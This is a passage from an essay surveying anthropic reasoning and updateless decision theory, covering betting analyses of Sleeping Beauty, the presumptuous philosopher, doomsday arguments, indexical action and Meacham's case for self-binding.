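For example, suppose each copy has a 50% chance of liking the ticket's color and so valuing the ticket at 5p more. The copies can still count on acting alike if the price is below 2/3 of a pound, or more than 5p above that. For prices in between, believing that they will act alike no longer guarantees that they will. Armstrong doesn't claim that rationality requires this extension, because agents who differ also need a way to divide what they gain.

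In the discussion under *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* (2017), he described the theory as a fragment of UDT, presented for people interested in puzzles about observers. Seven philosophy journals rejected the paper. He said the referees either thought it unimportant or were committed to answering such puzzles with probabilities.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom devised the presumptuous philosopher case as an objection to SIA. Physicists have two theories left, which seem equally likely, and one implies that the universe contains k times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother. He argues that, given that he exists, the universe with more observers is k times as likely. In Armstrong's version, k is a trillion trillion.

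Suppose there are also k times as many such philosophers in the larger universe, and each can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the universe is the larger one. If they care about the total, buying at price x is worth

½ × k(1 − x) − ½ × x,

which is positive when x is below k/(1+k). With k = 2, this is the 2/3 from Sleeping Beauty. With k at a trillion trillion, they will pay almost the full value of the ticket. If they care about the average, k drops out and they pay up to 1/2.

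The philosophers who care about the total accept the same odds as Bostrom's philosopher, but they give each theory a probability of 1/2. They take the bet because a win would be repeated k times and a loss would happen only once. If each universe contained just one such philosopher, their price for the bet would also be 1/2. SIA gives the same result, because the larger universe would then contain no more observers like him.

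Armstrong suspects that we find 2/3 natural for Beauty but k/(1+k) outrageous for the philosopher because we imagine Beauty sharing her winnings with her other self and the philosopher betting only for himself. A philosopher who doesn't care about his copies would bet at even odds, at least on one understanding of selfishness.

This answers the charge that the philosopher claims knowledge he can't have, but his behavior is still strange. Suppose the physicists run their experiment, and the result is a million times more likely if the universe is small. The philosophers who care about the total will still pay k/(k + 1,000,000), which is almost 1, for a ticket on the large universe. Armstrong says this is no more counterintuitive than maximizing expected utility when huge stakes have tiny probabilities. That seems right, but many people also find such gambles hard to accept.

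Dai raised the moral side of the case in *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher*, a LessWrong post from September 2009. In his version, the experiment costs a dollar. If the physicists skip it and wrongly assume that the universe is large, a power plant built on that theory will explode and kill someone. The agent's decision procedure runs k times as often in the large universe, so skipping the experiment saves k people a dollar each for every person it kills. Someone who adds up value will skip the experiment if k is large enough, while someone who averages value will compare a dollar with an even chance of a death and run it.

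Dai compared this to another of Yudkowsky's puzzles, which asks whether specks of dust in enough people's eyes could be worse than one person being tortured. A reader pointed out that someone who accepts SIA and maximizes utility must be willing to take a 50% risk of killing someone to save a dollar.

Another reader defended the philosopher's record, saying that the known universe has kept getting bigger, so anyone who had always predicted this would have been right. But someone else pointed out that the Steady State theory implied a larger universe than the Big Bang theory did, and it was rejected.

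Adding up everyone's winnings also causes trouble when there is no limit to how large the universe might be. One reader imagined an endless list of theories. The nth has probability 1/2ⁿ and allows a trillion times as many observers as the one before. SIA can't assign sensible probabilities to these theories, because the expected number of observers is infinite. Armstrong notes that his theory still works in such cases if utilities are bounded. But the utility of an agent who adds up everyone's winnings has no bound, so her sums diverge as SIA's do.

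### Betting on doomsday

The philosopher can also be presumptuous in the opposite direction, in a case with the same structure as the doomsday argument. If each universe contains only one such philosopher and he averages the winnings over everyone in it, a win in the large universe is averaged over k times as many people. He will then pay at most 1/(1+k) for his ticket, as though he were nearly certain that the universe is small.

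Suppose humanity will either die out early, after 200 billion people have lived, or survive until 200 trillion have lived, and ordinary evidence makes the two equally likely. You know roughly your place in the order of births, which is within the first 200 billion. SSA, with everyone who ever lives as the reference class, treats you as a random draw from them. Your exact place had a 1 in 200 billion chance of being drawn if humanity dies out early, and a 1 in 200 trillion chance if it survives. Early extinction therefore becomes a thousand times as likely as survival. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) stresses that the argument requires SSA. SIA leaves the odds even, because exactly one person has your place either way.

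To turn this into a decision, suppose you can buy a ticket that pays £1 if humanity survives. Let p be the ordinary probability of survival, ω the number of people who ever live if humanity dies out early, and Ω the number if it survives. If you care about the total, buying at price x is worth p(1 − x) − (1 − p)x, so you pay up to p. If you care about the average over everyone who ever lives, you divide the gain by Ω and the loss by ω. The highest price you will pay is then

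p′ = (p/Ω) / (p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω).

With the numbers above, this is 1/1,001, so you would pay about a tenth of a penny for a ticket that you think has an even chance of paying £1. SSA's probability of survival is also 1/1,001.

Armstrong derives p′ as the probability that an onlooker would infer from your bets if they wrongly thought you cared about the total. He also compares the ticket with one on an unrelated event that has the same probability. Someone who cares about the average prefers the unrelated ticket and would pay the normal price of p for it. She values money less in a world where more people will have lived, so her preference doesn't mean she is pessimistic about her chances in general or about humanity's.

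*Doomsday argument for Anthropic Decision Theory*, another of Armstrong's posts, shows that the same effect arises in a choice about saving, without copies or any uncertainty about who one is. Suppose humanity has a probability p of surviving into each new generation, and each new generation multiplies the number of people who have ever lived by q. A resource is worth 1 if people use it now and r if they leave it for the next generation. Someone who adds up value across people will save it if pr is above 1, and someone who averages value over everyone who has ever lived will save it if pr/q is above 1. If p is 0.8 and q is 1.2, averaging alone raises the return needed to justify saving from 1.25 to 1.5.

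Averaging also reproduces other odd results of SSA. Bostrom imagined a world government that tries to prevent harmful gamma-ray bursts by resolving to create vast numbers of extra people if one occurs. Under SSA, this resolution makes a burst less likely. In *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* (2018), Armstrong points out that a government that cares about average welfare has a reason to make this resolution even if it can't affect the bursts, because the extra people would dilute the suffering. Most people would consider this a poor reason to create them, which counts against averaging as an account of what matters.

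Adding up leads to its own doomsday argument, based on one by the researcher Katja Grace. Something seems to stop life from filling the universe, and this obstacle may come before or after a civilization reaches our stage. SIA favors the later obstacle, because more civilizations then get as far as ours. To turn this into a decision, suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, and that a later obstacle would destroy a civilization with probability d unless it gives up C to protect itself. If survival is worth B, a civilization that cares only about itself protects itself when C is below dB/2.

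Now suppose there are m civilizations at our stage if the obstacle is later, but only ours if it is earlier. Suppose also that they all decide alike and care about the total. Paying loses C if the obstacle is earlier and gains a net m(dB − C) if it is later, so they pay if C is below dB × m/(m + 1). To an outsider, they seem almost certain that the danger lies ahead. This threshold matches the price in the presumptuous philosopher case, with m in place of k.

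A reader objected that betting on doom is different from believing in it. In the original argument, your place in the order of births is evidence about how long humanity will last, whether you care about totals or averages. Armstrong's calculations explain why someone might act as if she accepted that argument, but they don't refute it. He rejects the question it is meant to answer, because he thinks probabilities of being one observer rather than another have no meaning.

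### Ways of counting and ways of adding

The prices depend on how much weight each world has in your decision. Suppose a world has prior probability P, and n people in it face your decision and bet separately. Its weight is P × n if you add up their winnings, or P × n/N if you average them over the N people you care about. SIA gives the world the first weight and SSA gives it the second, if n is the number of observers with your evidence and N is the size of the reference class.

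| Ticket | Highest price when adding up (matches SIA) | Highest price when averaging (matches SSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, with one or two copies | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| The larger universe, with k times as many philosophers | k/(1+k) | 1/2 |
| Humanity's survival | p | p′ |

The match extends to SSA's problem with reference classes. If Beauty averages over her copies and b bystanders, who exist however the coin lands, she pays up to 2(1+b)/(4+3b) for the ticket on tails. This price is 1/2 with no bystanders and 4/7 with one, and it approaches 2/3 as their number grows. A halfer's credence in tails takes the same values when the reference class includes the bystanders.

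Halfers and thirders don't disagree about the green-room bet, because it pays once per world and the number of people is always twenty. When each person bets separately and the number of people varies, they disagree about how to add up value. Different kinds of selfishness can match either side.

Dai wrote that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". One reader complained that this only moves the question to an unspecified "preference", and a reader of Armstrong's 2018 post said that a theory about observers shouldn't refer to morality at all. Another reader of that post answered with an example that involves no copies. Agent A guesses how a coin landed. If A correctly guesses heads, A gets $100, and if A correctly guesses tails, two strangers get $100 each. What A should guess depends on how much A cares about the strangers, and nobody thinks this is a defect in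 decision theory. The example shows that a choice can depend on values, but it doesn't show that the credence does.

Dai saw three ways to respond to the link between beliefs and ethics. Someone with firmer views about what to believe than about ethics could adjust her ethics to fit, and someone in the opposite position could adjust her beliefs. The third response was to deny that the two should be so closely connected. Dai himself had gone back and forth between the first two. He had argued at one time for giving some individuals less weight than others, using a measure based on complexity, and at another that the choice of a prior is more or less arbitrary.

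## Is the uncertainty dissolved, or moved somewhere else?

An updateless agent makes decisions without assigning a probability to being one copy rather than another. This may be because there was never anything to be uncertain about, or the theory may only have moved the uncertainty into the agent's prior and values. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Bayesian probability as an approximate theory of uncertainty?* took the first view. Replying to someone who had described UDT as a way to make decisions under indexical uncertainty, the commenter said it is a way to reason without indexical uncertainty.

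### You as an algorithm

You can wonder which copy you are only if you are a particular body in a particular room. The commenter identified "you" with the abstract algorithm that makes your decisions. If someone duplicates you, a second body runs the algorithm, but there is still only one algorithm, so there is no question of which one you are. On this view, the only uncertainty left is logical uncertainty about how the algorithm's output will affect each possible world. In the vaccine game, "Am I the original or the clone?" has no answer, because you are running in both rooms.

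Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, thinks of an agent as a particular arrangement of physical stuff that we can usefully describe as making decisions. He can infer from his own deliberation what similar arrangements are probably doing, but he sees no reason to count them as the same agent as himself. He never has several streams of experience at once, so he expects that if someone copied him, he would go on to have only one copy's experiences. He admits that it would be arbitrary which copy's, and that it is also reasonable to say there is no fact about what you will experience, because your future selves are different people.

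Both sides can agree about which buttons the copies press. UDT's formula gives a policy for the program S the same value whether you are the program or one of the bodies running it. So an agent can choose well without asking which copy it is, but this doesn't show that the question is meaningless. For example, when Sleeping Beauty wakes up, it is either Monday or Tuesday, and a calendar would show which.

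Identifying yourself with an algorithm also works less well when other agents are only similar to you. Dai's theory allows another program to agree with yours on some inputs and not on others, but it is hard to see how you could be partly the same algorithm as someone else.

### Weights that have to come from somewhere

Another participant thought the commenter's point was fair but wasn't fully convinced. Ordinary decision theory maximizes a weighted sum, and you need the weights before you can decide. This causes trouble for the absent-minded driver, because his probability of being at the first exit depends on his decision. But UDT also maximizes a weighted sum, with weights that the participant called "degrees of caring" about different mathematical structures, and the participant asked whether the same trouble could arise there.

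A puzzle from the same discussion helps to answer this. Every day for ten days, you choose between a red envelope and a blue one, and one of them contains $1,000. You forget each day before the next. On the first day, the money has a 60% chance of being in the red envelope. On every later day, it is in the color you didn't choose on the first day. If you choose red with probability p each day, your expected winnings in thousands of dollars are

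0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) + 9 × 2p(1 − p).

Always choosing red earns $600 on average, and the envelope you open is empty 94% of the time. Tossing a coin each day earns $5,000. The best value of p is 91/180, which earns about 56 cents more than the coin.

The chance of finding money in the envelope in your hand depends on how you decided to pick it up, so you can't use that chance to work out what to do. The 60% doesn't depend on anything you do, and it is the only probability about the envelopes that an updateless agent needs. The commenter's own, more general reply was that agents do run into trouble when they know too much about their own decisions in advance, but that this is a problem about the output of an algorithm, and so about logical uncertainty.

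This deals with the worry about circular weights, at least when the prior is fixed independently of the choice. It doesn't explain where the weights come from when no puzzle-setter supplies them.

Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considered four interpretations of the weights on possible worlds. If only one world is real, they could be beliefs about which one it is. If all possible worlds are real, they could be beliefs about which one you are in, which would bring back indexical uncertainty on a larger scale. They could also measure how real each world is, or how much you care about it.

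Dai's main objection to all four was that the weights seem arbitrary. A prior is meant to represent total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. One popular proposal gives more weight to worlds that a shorter computer program can generate, but a program's length depends on the computer, and someone has to choose the computer. Dai leaned towards the view that the weights measure how much someone cares about each world, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He acknowledged that this might just add another hard problem to those already labelled "values", where it may never be solved.

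One reader asked why, in that case, he shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes his way. Dai replied that the reader presumably does care about other worlds, and that people don't change their utility functions to make everything infinitely good either. He asked whether the reader would put all his money into lottery tickets if he had a watertight proof that every possible world is real. If not, Dai suggested, perhaps he already cares more about simple worlds. The reader thought this was a good point, but he still wondered what he would actually experience, and said he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it had failed.

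Matolcsi (2026) gives a blunter example in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. If a friend says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, it seems inadequate to answer that tastes differ. Yet an objective rule that favors short programs doesn't clearly refute the friend, because "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" is a very short program on some contrived computer.

*PSA: There's a third option in the "measure problem"*, a 2026 LessWrong post, objects that a simplicity prior seems to imply caring more about people who are easier to find in the universe, and that weights based on caring seem "a bit unmotivated". It suggests dropping weights and adding up everything in all possible worlds, using a kind of arithmetic in which infinity plus one is more than infinity. But the total may depend on the order of addition, which could bring back an arbitrary choice.

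Every theory that uses a prior, including ordinary Bayesian reasoning, faces some of this. UDT also has the problem of deciding how much each copy within a world should count. One LessWrong contributor said he had always thought of his preferences as being about his own future, such as wanting a high chance of chocolate. UDT required him to decide whether an extra copy of him eating slightly worse chocolate would make things better or worse overall. He complained that Dai had invented the theory to understand reasoning about observers, but that it "mostly pushes the problem under the rug".

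*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) raises much the same doubt. UDT treats different approaches to reasoning about observers as different preferences, which "seems to sidestep the problem". Dai asked whether this was correct and, if so, where the preferences come from. Vanessa Kosoy replied that the prior, at least, is subjective. Agents with a given prior tend to do well in the worlds to which that prior gives more weight, so no prior is best everywhere. Dai said he would find an arbitrary choice of prior unsatisfying, though he had been more willing to accept one in 2009.

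The charge that UDT moves the problem is fair, at least for the weights within a world. People can give reasons for expecting the sun to rise, but few have a settled view on whether two identical pieces of chocolate, both forgotten, are better than one.

### Belief without a decision

DiGiovanni objects to looking for these answers in a person's preferences at all. He thinks beliefs are basic, and that you form them before you use them to choose. You form them by checking that your degrees of confidence match what you actually expect and satisfy principles that seem right, such as giving equal credence to possibilities you can't tell apart. When he forms beliefs about the world, he doesn't seem to be asking how much he cares about different worlds.

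DiGiovanni argues against a view he calls pragmatism, which says that a rule for updating has no justification apart from the decisions it leads to. On this view, Beauty should reason like a thirder if she accepts causal decision theory and like a double halfer if she accepts evidential decision theory. If she is unsure which theory is right, she would have to revise her opinion about the coin whenever she came across a good argument about rational choice. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject where people's beliefs should depend on their decision theory or on whom they care about.

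He also imagines a life with only one decision, so there is no series of bets to lose and no long run. It would be odd to conclude that in such a life any belief is as good as any other. He thinks it is inconsistent to prefer some priors because they are simpler, as Paul Christiano does, while refusing to consider similar reasons for preferring some updating rules.

One reader agreed that adjusting beliefs to suit a decision theory was bizarre, but took this as a sign that something in DiGiovanni's combination of views was wrong.

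DiGiovanni's positive argument starts with a world that contains n observers, k of whom see what you see. If you exist in that world and are equally likely to be any of its observers, the chance that you see this is k/n. We then multiply by the chance that you exist there at all. If you were bound to exist, the likelihood is k/n, as under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) with all observers as the reference class. If your chance of existing is proportional to the number of observers, n cancels and the likelihood is proportional to k, as under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA).

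This derives both rules neatly without mentioning bets, but it assumes that you could have been any of the observers. DiGiovanni has some sympathy for the alternative that you could only have been the person you are, and concedes that the chance of your existing is a strange quantity. Someone who thinks she is an algorithm would reject the question from the start.

Armstrong, by contrast, doesn't use probabilities of being one observer rather than another. A participant in the Bayesian probability discussion defended the broader idea that decisions come first and the purpose of beliefs is to inform them. The participant described a deliberately stupid theory of reasoning in which your state of belief is a large sheet of paper listing everything you have observed, and you update by adding a line at the bottom. The participant then asked what makes probability theory better than this, and thought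 the best answer was that it tells you how to make decisions.

Another participant pointed out that the statistician L. J. Savage had based probability on decisions in 1954. A third suspected that this approach fails for uncertainty about one's place, because of Dai's argument that such uncertainty violates the independence axiom. If so, it may not be possible to derive a probability of being a particular copy from decisions.

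Matolcsi thinks that even anticipation and surprise are kinds of bet. In his view, anticipating an event means betting some of your time on thinking about its consequences, and being surprised means losing such a bet. When someone asks him for a probability in a puzzle about observers, he asks what exactly the bet is.

He illustrates this with chocolate. Each time Beauty wakes, she can choose to get a piece if the coin landed heads, or to get a piece if a random number generator gives a number below p. Her probability of heads is the p that makes her indifferent. If eating two identical pieces and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one, this is 1/3. If it is no better than eating one, she cares only about the chance of eating any chocolate. Choosing heads gives her a chance of 1/2. Choosing the generator gives her

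½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²),

which equals 1/2 when p is about 0.382. Her "probability" that a fair coin landed heads therefore depends on her view of repeated pleasures.

Matolcsi takes this as a reason to stop using probabilities in such cases. DiGiovanni could take it as a reason not to define them by bets. The example does seem to count against that definition, because a question about how a coin landed doesn't sound like a question about chocolate. But it doesn't show which number Beauty should give instead.

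### Predicting and testing theories

Suppose an updateless agent is about to be copied and asks what it will see next. It can say that one copy will see a red wall and another a green one, and what each should do, but it can't say that it will probably see red. One LessWrong contributor could not accept this. If you went through many copying experiments, you would remember a certain proportion of each result, so it seems there should be some proportion to expect. He wondered whether it might depend on the thickness of the silicon in the computers running the copies.

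But remembered proportions can be a poor guide to action. In one example from that discussion, an experimenter makes two copies of a man, and all three guess whether they are the original. For each correct guess, a further copy of the guesser gets a cake. The experimenter then deletes everyone except the original and starts again. The survivor remembers having been the original every time, yet guessing "copy" produces twice as many cakes as guessing "original". The contributor objected that killing observers to change the proportions was cheating. If we count everyone who learns the answer, only a third are originals.

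A similar difficulty arises in science, because some theories imply a universe so large that every possible observation occurs somewhere. Suppose two such theories are equally likely, and each implies that a billion laboratories are making the same measurement. Under the first theory, the instrument reads "high" in 99% of the laboratories, and under the second, it does so in 1%. Some laboratories get a "high" reading under either theory, so seeing one doesn't rule out either. Yet a physicist who saw it would take it as strong evidence for the first.

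An updateless agent can behave like that physicist. Suppose each laboratory with a "high" reading can bet on the first theory, and the agent cares about the total winnings. Like the copies with calculators, it should accept odds of up to 99 to 1. But if all these laboratories make one joint bet with a single prize, as in the green rooms, it should accept only even odds. The agent can therefore use experiments in the ordinary way when each laboratory's decision has separate consequences, but it has no single figure for how strongly the reading supports the theory that applies whatever is at stake.

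In *The tyranny of the objective*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that all ordinary evidence is about how things are here and now, and that we should start with probabilities for centred worlds, which mark a point of view, rather than for worlds that don't. He applies this to whether our evidence supports the existence of many universes. Suppose each universe has a 10% chance of containing one observer. Our evidence is that this universe is inhabited. If there are two universes and we start out equally likely to be in either, empty or not, the chance that ours is inhabited is 10%, the same as if there were only one, so the evidence favors neither hypothesis. It would favor two universes if we had learned only that there is at least one observer, because the chance of that is 10% with one universe and 19% with two.

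An updateless agent can reproduce both of these answers, and a third, depending on the bet and on what it values. Suppose each observer can bet that there are two universes. The agent gives two universes 1.9 times the weight of one if there is a single prize however many observers bet. It gives two universes twice the weight if it adds up the observers' winnings, and equal weight if it averages the winnings over universes, including empty ones.

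Even a prior over worlds may contain hidden information about our place in them. The physicist Sean Carroll imagined two theories that differ only in whether ten trillion intelligent lizards live near the star Tau Ceti. If we treat ourselves as random observers, the fact that we are human seems to count heavily against the theory with lizards. Schwarz (2021) replies in *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* that we identify Tau Ceti by its relation to us, so the theory with lizards already implies that they live somewhere else. To keep its prior free of self-location, an updateless agent would have to describe worlds without using names like "Tau Ceti".

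*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities*, a 2018 LessWrong post, is an attempt to give the agent something closer to learning. In each round of a game, there is a 1 in 11 chance that you will become 100 copies. Otherwise nothing happens. You choose whether everyone who exists afterwards gets a dollar if the copying happened or if it didn't. Everyone then plays again, remembering the earlier rounds. SIA makes copying ten times as likely as no copying, and SSA makes it a tenth as likely.

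The agent values each final copy by the average of the weights that SIA and SSA give it. Consider a player who remembers five rounds with copying and three without. SIA gives this history a weight of (10/11)⁵ × (1/11)³, and SSA gives it (1/11)⁵ × (10/11)³, which is a hundred times smaller. Almost all the value at stake in the player's next choice therefore comes from the SIA weights, so under the agent's policy this player bets on copying. A player who remembers mostly rounds without copying bets the other way. Each player seems to have learned which rule is true, although the agent never changed its values.

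A commenter objected that you could get any pattern of "learning" by choosing how much to value each copy's money. You could even get a pattern that breaks the rules of probability by valuing money after heads, tails, heads but caring very little about it after the next toss, however that lands. This objection is serious because it means the apparent lesson was already in the values. The post concedes that someone who favors neither rule can't tell what the players are learning. If many people played, most of the resulting players would end up believing SIA, but for most of the original players, most of their descendants would end up believing SSA.

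### Acting here

The copies in numbered rooms receive different inputs, and something has to carry out f*(X), the action the policy gives for input X, in the right room. The first-person perspective may have been present all along in the input X.

In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) deny that action requires any first-person thought, against the tradition that began with Perry's shopper. In their example, François is about to be shot and ducks under a table. They think we can fully explain this by saying that he believes François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes François will be safe if François ducks. He needn't also believe "I am François". On one model they offer, each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform. An intention leads to action if it matches something in the inventory and otherwise does nothing.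 They claim only that an agent could work this way, not that people do.

In another of their examples, the absent-minded executive Jeeve Stobs has assistants who monitor his brain. When he wants a beer, they bring him one, so he never needs to know where the beer is or where he is. A program that follows UDT is in a similar position. The copy in room 1 presses that room's button because its output controls the hand there.

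The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* describes several replies. José Luis Bermúdez argues that François could have all these beliefs and still not duck if he thought he was someone else. Against this, Cappelen and Dever can draw on Ruth Millikan's older suggestion that each of us has a mental name for the person whose body we know how to move. Millikan also asked what know-how has to do with indexicals. If François thinks of himself under that name, it is doubtful that he could coherently think he was someone else.

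Dilip Ninan's objection involves a bystander, Anais, who has the same beliefs and desires about François but runs for help. In the inventory model, the option "François ducks" is available only to François. But both of them can duck, so the model doesn't explain why only he does. UDT can explain this better because François sees a gun pointing towards him and Anais sees one pointing away from her, so the same policy can give "duck" for his input and "run for help" for hers.

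This explanation relies on inputs that show the world from a particular place. It leaves open whether an agent that uses them knows where it is or just has a mechanism that works. Cappelen and Dever describe an agent as noticing that an intention matches its inventory, which sounds like knowledge. But according to a review of their earlier book, *The Inessential Indexical*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the agent need not be aware of the match.

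Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, agrees that indexicals as such aren't essential, but argues that common kinds of action require a special awareness of one's own relation to one's surroundings. If Smith and Jones both want Smith's arm to go up, Smith can raise it, while Jones has to reach over and lift it. Prosser is willing to attribute a belief to something whenever this helps explain what it does. By that standard, a program that presses A because its wall has a "1" on it arguably believes that it is in room 1, though by a stricter one it may just have a lookup table.

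Either way, the agent can use information about its location without assigning probabilities to locations. If the number is missing from the wall, the agent has received a different input, and the best policy for that input may be to search the room for a number.

Time may be a harder case. Morgan, in *Temporal indexicals are essential*, leaves open whether action requires thoughts about "I", but thinks the case for "now" is conclusive. You could perhaps use one mental name for yourself all your life, but the present is always a different moment. A program can avoid the problem because it acts when it runs. Someone who plans to leave at noon has to realize that it is noon, though a policy can handle this too if its input includes the time.

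Stephan Torre's objection to the inventory model is a bigger problem for UDT. Suppose Anais has a magical power to make François duck but doesn't know it. She presumably won't use it, so an action must be available to her and she must believe that it is. An updateless agent likewise has to know which events in the world depend on its output.

Suppose a programmer mistakenly gives an agent the source code of a program that controls a different machine. The agent correctly works out what that program should do, and then does it itself. Everything it believes about the other program may be true, but it doesn't know that it is not that program. A working agent may never need to think "I am S", but only because its programmer has already matched the source code to the machine.

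Dai pointed out in 2023 that UDT assumes an agent has its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols. This makes how its decisions correlate with other agents' decisions a well-defined mathematical problem. Humans don't have their source code and inputs in this form, and Dai asked how they are supposed to reason about such correlations.

Kosoy suggested that people might have something like this access unconsciously, as an intuitive sense of which minds count as "you". She also thought that a version of her theory might allow an agent to be uncertain about its source code, or that we could model people as a kind of agent that doesn't need this access. She tied these answers to different ways of fixing a more serious problem with applying her theory to humans, so they are proposals for further work.

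An agent that is uncertain about its own source code could know every program in the world and still not know which one it was. It would be in the position of Lewis's two gods, and identifying "you" with an algorithm wouldn't help.

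## Would an agent that updates choose to stop?

Someone who updates on what she learns can sometimes see in advance that updating will leave her worse off. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised a case where this happens to a person who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), and *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) examines what follows from the case.

The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you place each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Whichever you hear, the Red Sox look better, because a win on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a loss costs $1 instead of $2. So you bet on the Red Sox every time, and you can expect to lose $7 over the series. If you ignored the predictor and always bet on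 the Yankees, you could expect to win $7.

You can work this out before the first game, and EDT itself will then tell you to bind yourself to the Yankees if you can. The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent expects to make choices after learning something.
2. It foresees that it will then choose in a way that has lower expected utility, by its present probabilities, than some other way of choosing.
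3. It can change how its later self will decide.
4. So it makes the change, provided the change costs less than it gains.

Causal decision theory (CDT) does well on the baseball bets because the predictor's announcement has no effect on who wins. But the same argument applies to CDT in counterfactual mugging. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that causal and evidential reasoners both refuse to pay the mugger once the coin has landed, though both would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand.

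Sleeping Beauty can put a price on the change. Suppose she is a thirder who uses EDT and faces Briggs's bets, which lose her $4.70 however the coin lands. Refusing Sunday's bet doesn't help, because she will still accept the bet at each waking, which is worth −$4.85 by Sunday's even odds. If she could commit to refusing the waking bet, she could take only Sunday's bet, which is worth 15 cents. On Sunday she should therefore pay up to $4.85 to bind herself. DiGiovanni defends her combination of views in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, and agrees that she should commit herself if she gets the chance.

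### What the agent would change into

An agent that accepts this argument won't necessarily turn into one that follows UDT. Suppose one predictor examined a causal reasoner yesterday and has already filled the boxes in Newcomb's problem, and another will examine her tomorrow. Changing herself today can affect only tomorrow's prediction, so she will become someone who takes one box from tomorrow's predictor and both boxes from yesterday's. The second premise is false by her standards for yesterday's boxes, because she thinks her later self would do best by taking both. Meacham makes the same point with a predictor who made the forecast before the agent was born. UDT takes one box in all of these cases.

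Some reasons for binding yourself have nothing to do with how you make decisions. If you know that a coin landed heads but will forget this before you can bet on it, you would want to bind yourself to bet on heads. If you expect to stop caring about other people and care only about money, you might bind yourself to give your money away. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar would bind herself not to drink, if she could, so that she could go there. Meacham sets these cases aside and asks whether a decision theory recommends itself to someone who expects to update properly, keep the same values and follow the theory.

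EDT still fails this test. Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, so you see whether the $1 million is there before you choose. Causal and evidential reasoners take both boxes whatever they see, so the predictor nearly always leaves out the million. Someone who would leave the $1,000 behind even if they saw that the other box was empty usually finds the million in it. EDT therefore recommends, before the prediction is made, being someone who would leave the $1,000 behind.

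### Does the wish to be bound count against updating?

One can accept the whole argument and still deny that it shows anything wrong with updating. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne took this view in a 2004 paper about a problem with no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, and finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its fraction of the apple to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, and expulsion is worth −10 to her.

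Accepting one more piece never changes whether Eve takes finitely or infinitely many, so she is better off accepting each piece, whatever she does about the others. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she would take, say, the first hundred pieces and stop. The three philosophers conclude that her decision theory is not at fault, and that rational people who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations.

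The general version of this defence, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against it. He rejects it because giving Eve a way to bind herself creates a different problem with more options, and a good result there doesn't excuse a bad result in the original. He notes that omniscience would be useful too, but we don't ignore what a theory recommends to people who aren't omniscient.

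He would excuse a theory if no theory could do better without binding. But some can, and he constructs one. His "committal decision theory" tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do, whether or not she ever had the chance. It gives a strategy S the value

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w. The term iu(w) is the utility of w by the agent's initial values, and ic(w : S) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows S. This supposition can be causal or evidential. The agent does whatever the best strategy prescribes for her current situation, including her current credences, so what she has learned still affects what she does. She needs no willpower, and she needn't have made any plan.

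This is very close to UDT, and people often object to both by asking why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by her initial credences instead of what seems reasonable by her present ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by her present credences, the question assumes the theory under dispute. If it means following committal decision theory, she is already being reasonable. He argues for committal decision theory on the grounds that it gives more intuitive recommendations in several cases, but he admits that some of its other recommendations are strange. The evidential version recommends taking only one transparent box, and the theory recommends that the alcoholic go to the bar even if she expects to drink. He therefore concludes only that standard decision theory has a real defect, which other considerations might outweigh.

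In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (March 2026), DiGiovanni rejects this way of supporting a theory. He imagines a friend who plays a dice game at a casino without knowing the odds, and who infers that he must be likely to win because it seems obvious that he should play. DiGiovanni thinks decision theorists make the same mistake when they adopt a theory because it gives the answers they already wanted. "You should choose this" means that you have good reasons to choose it, so your conviction that you should can't be one of those reasons. It can only help you look for them. This is a fair criticism of Meacham's last step, but it applies equally to anyone who rejects UDT just because paying a mugger for nothing seems absurd.

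Pettigrew's *On choosing how to choose* (2023) gives an argument that doesn't rely on such convictions. He thinks a bad result in one series of choices proves little, because a theory that does badly in one situation may make up for it in others. So he asks whether a theory would recommend itself if you used it to choose among decision theories, taking into account all the problems you might face. If it wouldn't, he argues, it can't be correct, because a correct theory gives the right answers about what is rational, and it could hardly be irrational for an ideal agent to use such a theory.

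However, a theory could be irrational even if someone pays you to use it. Gibbard and Harper gave this reply in defense of causal reasoners who miss out on the million in Newcomb's problem. They argued that if a predictor richly rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Pettigrew shows that expected utility theory recommends itself, but he uses a version in which the state of the world doesn't depend on what you choose. A predictor who responds to how you make decisions violates that assumption. His self-recommendation test therefore doesn't settle the cases that motivate UDT, unless one already agrees that a theory should recommend itself even when such predictors exist.

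### Earlier and later selves

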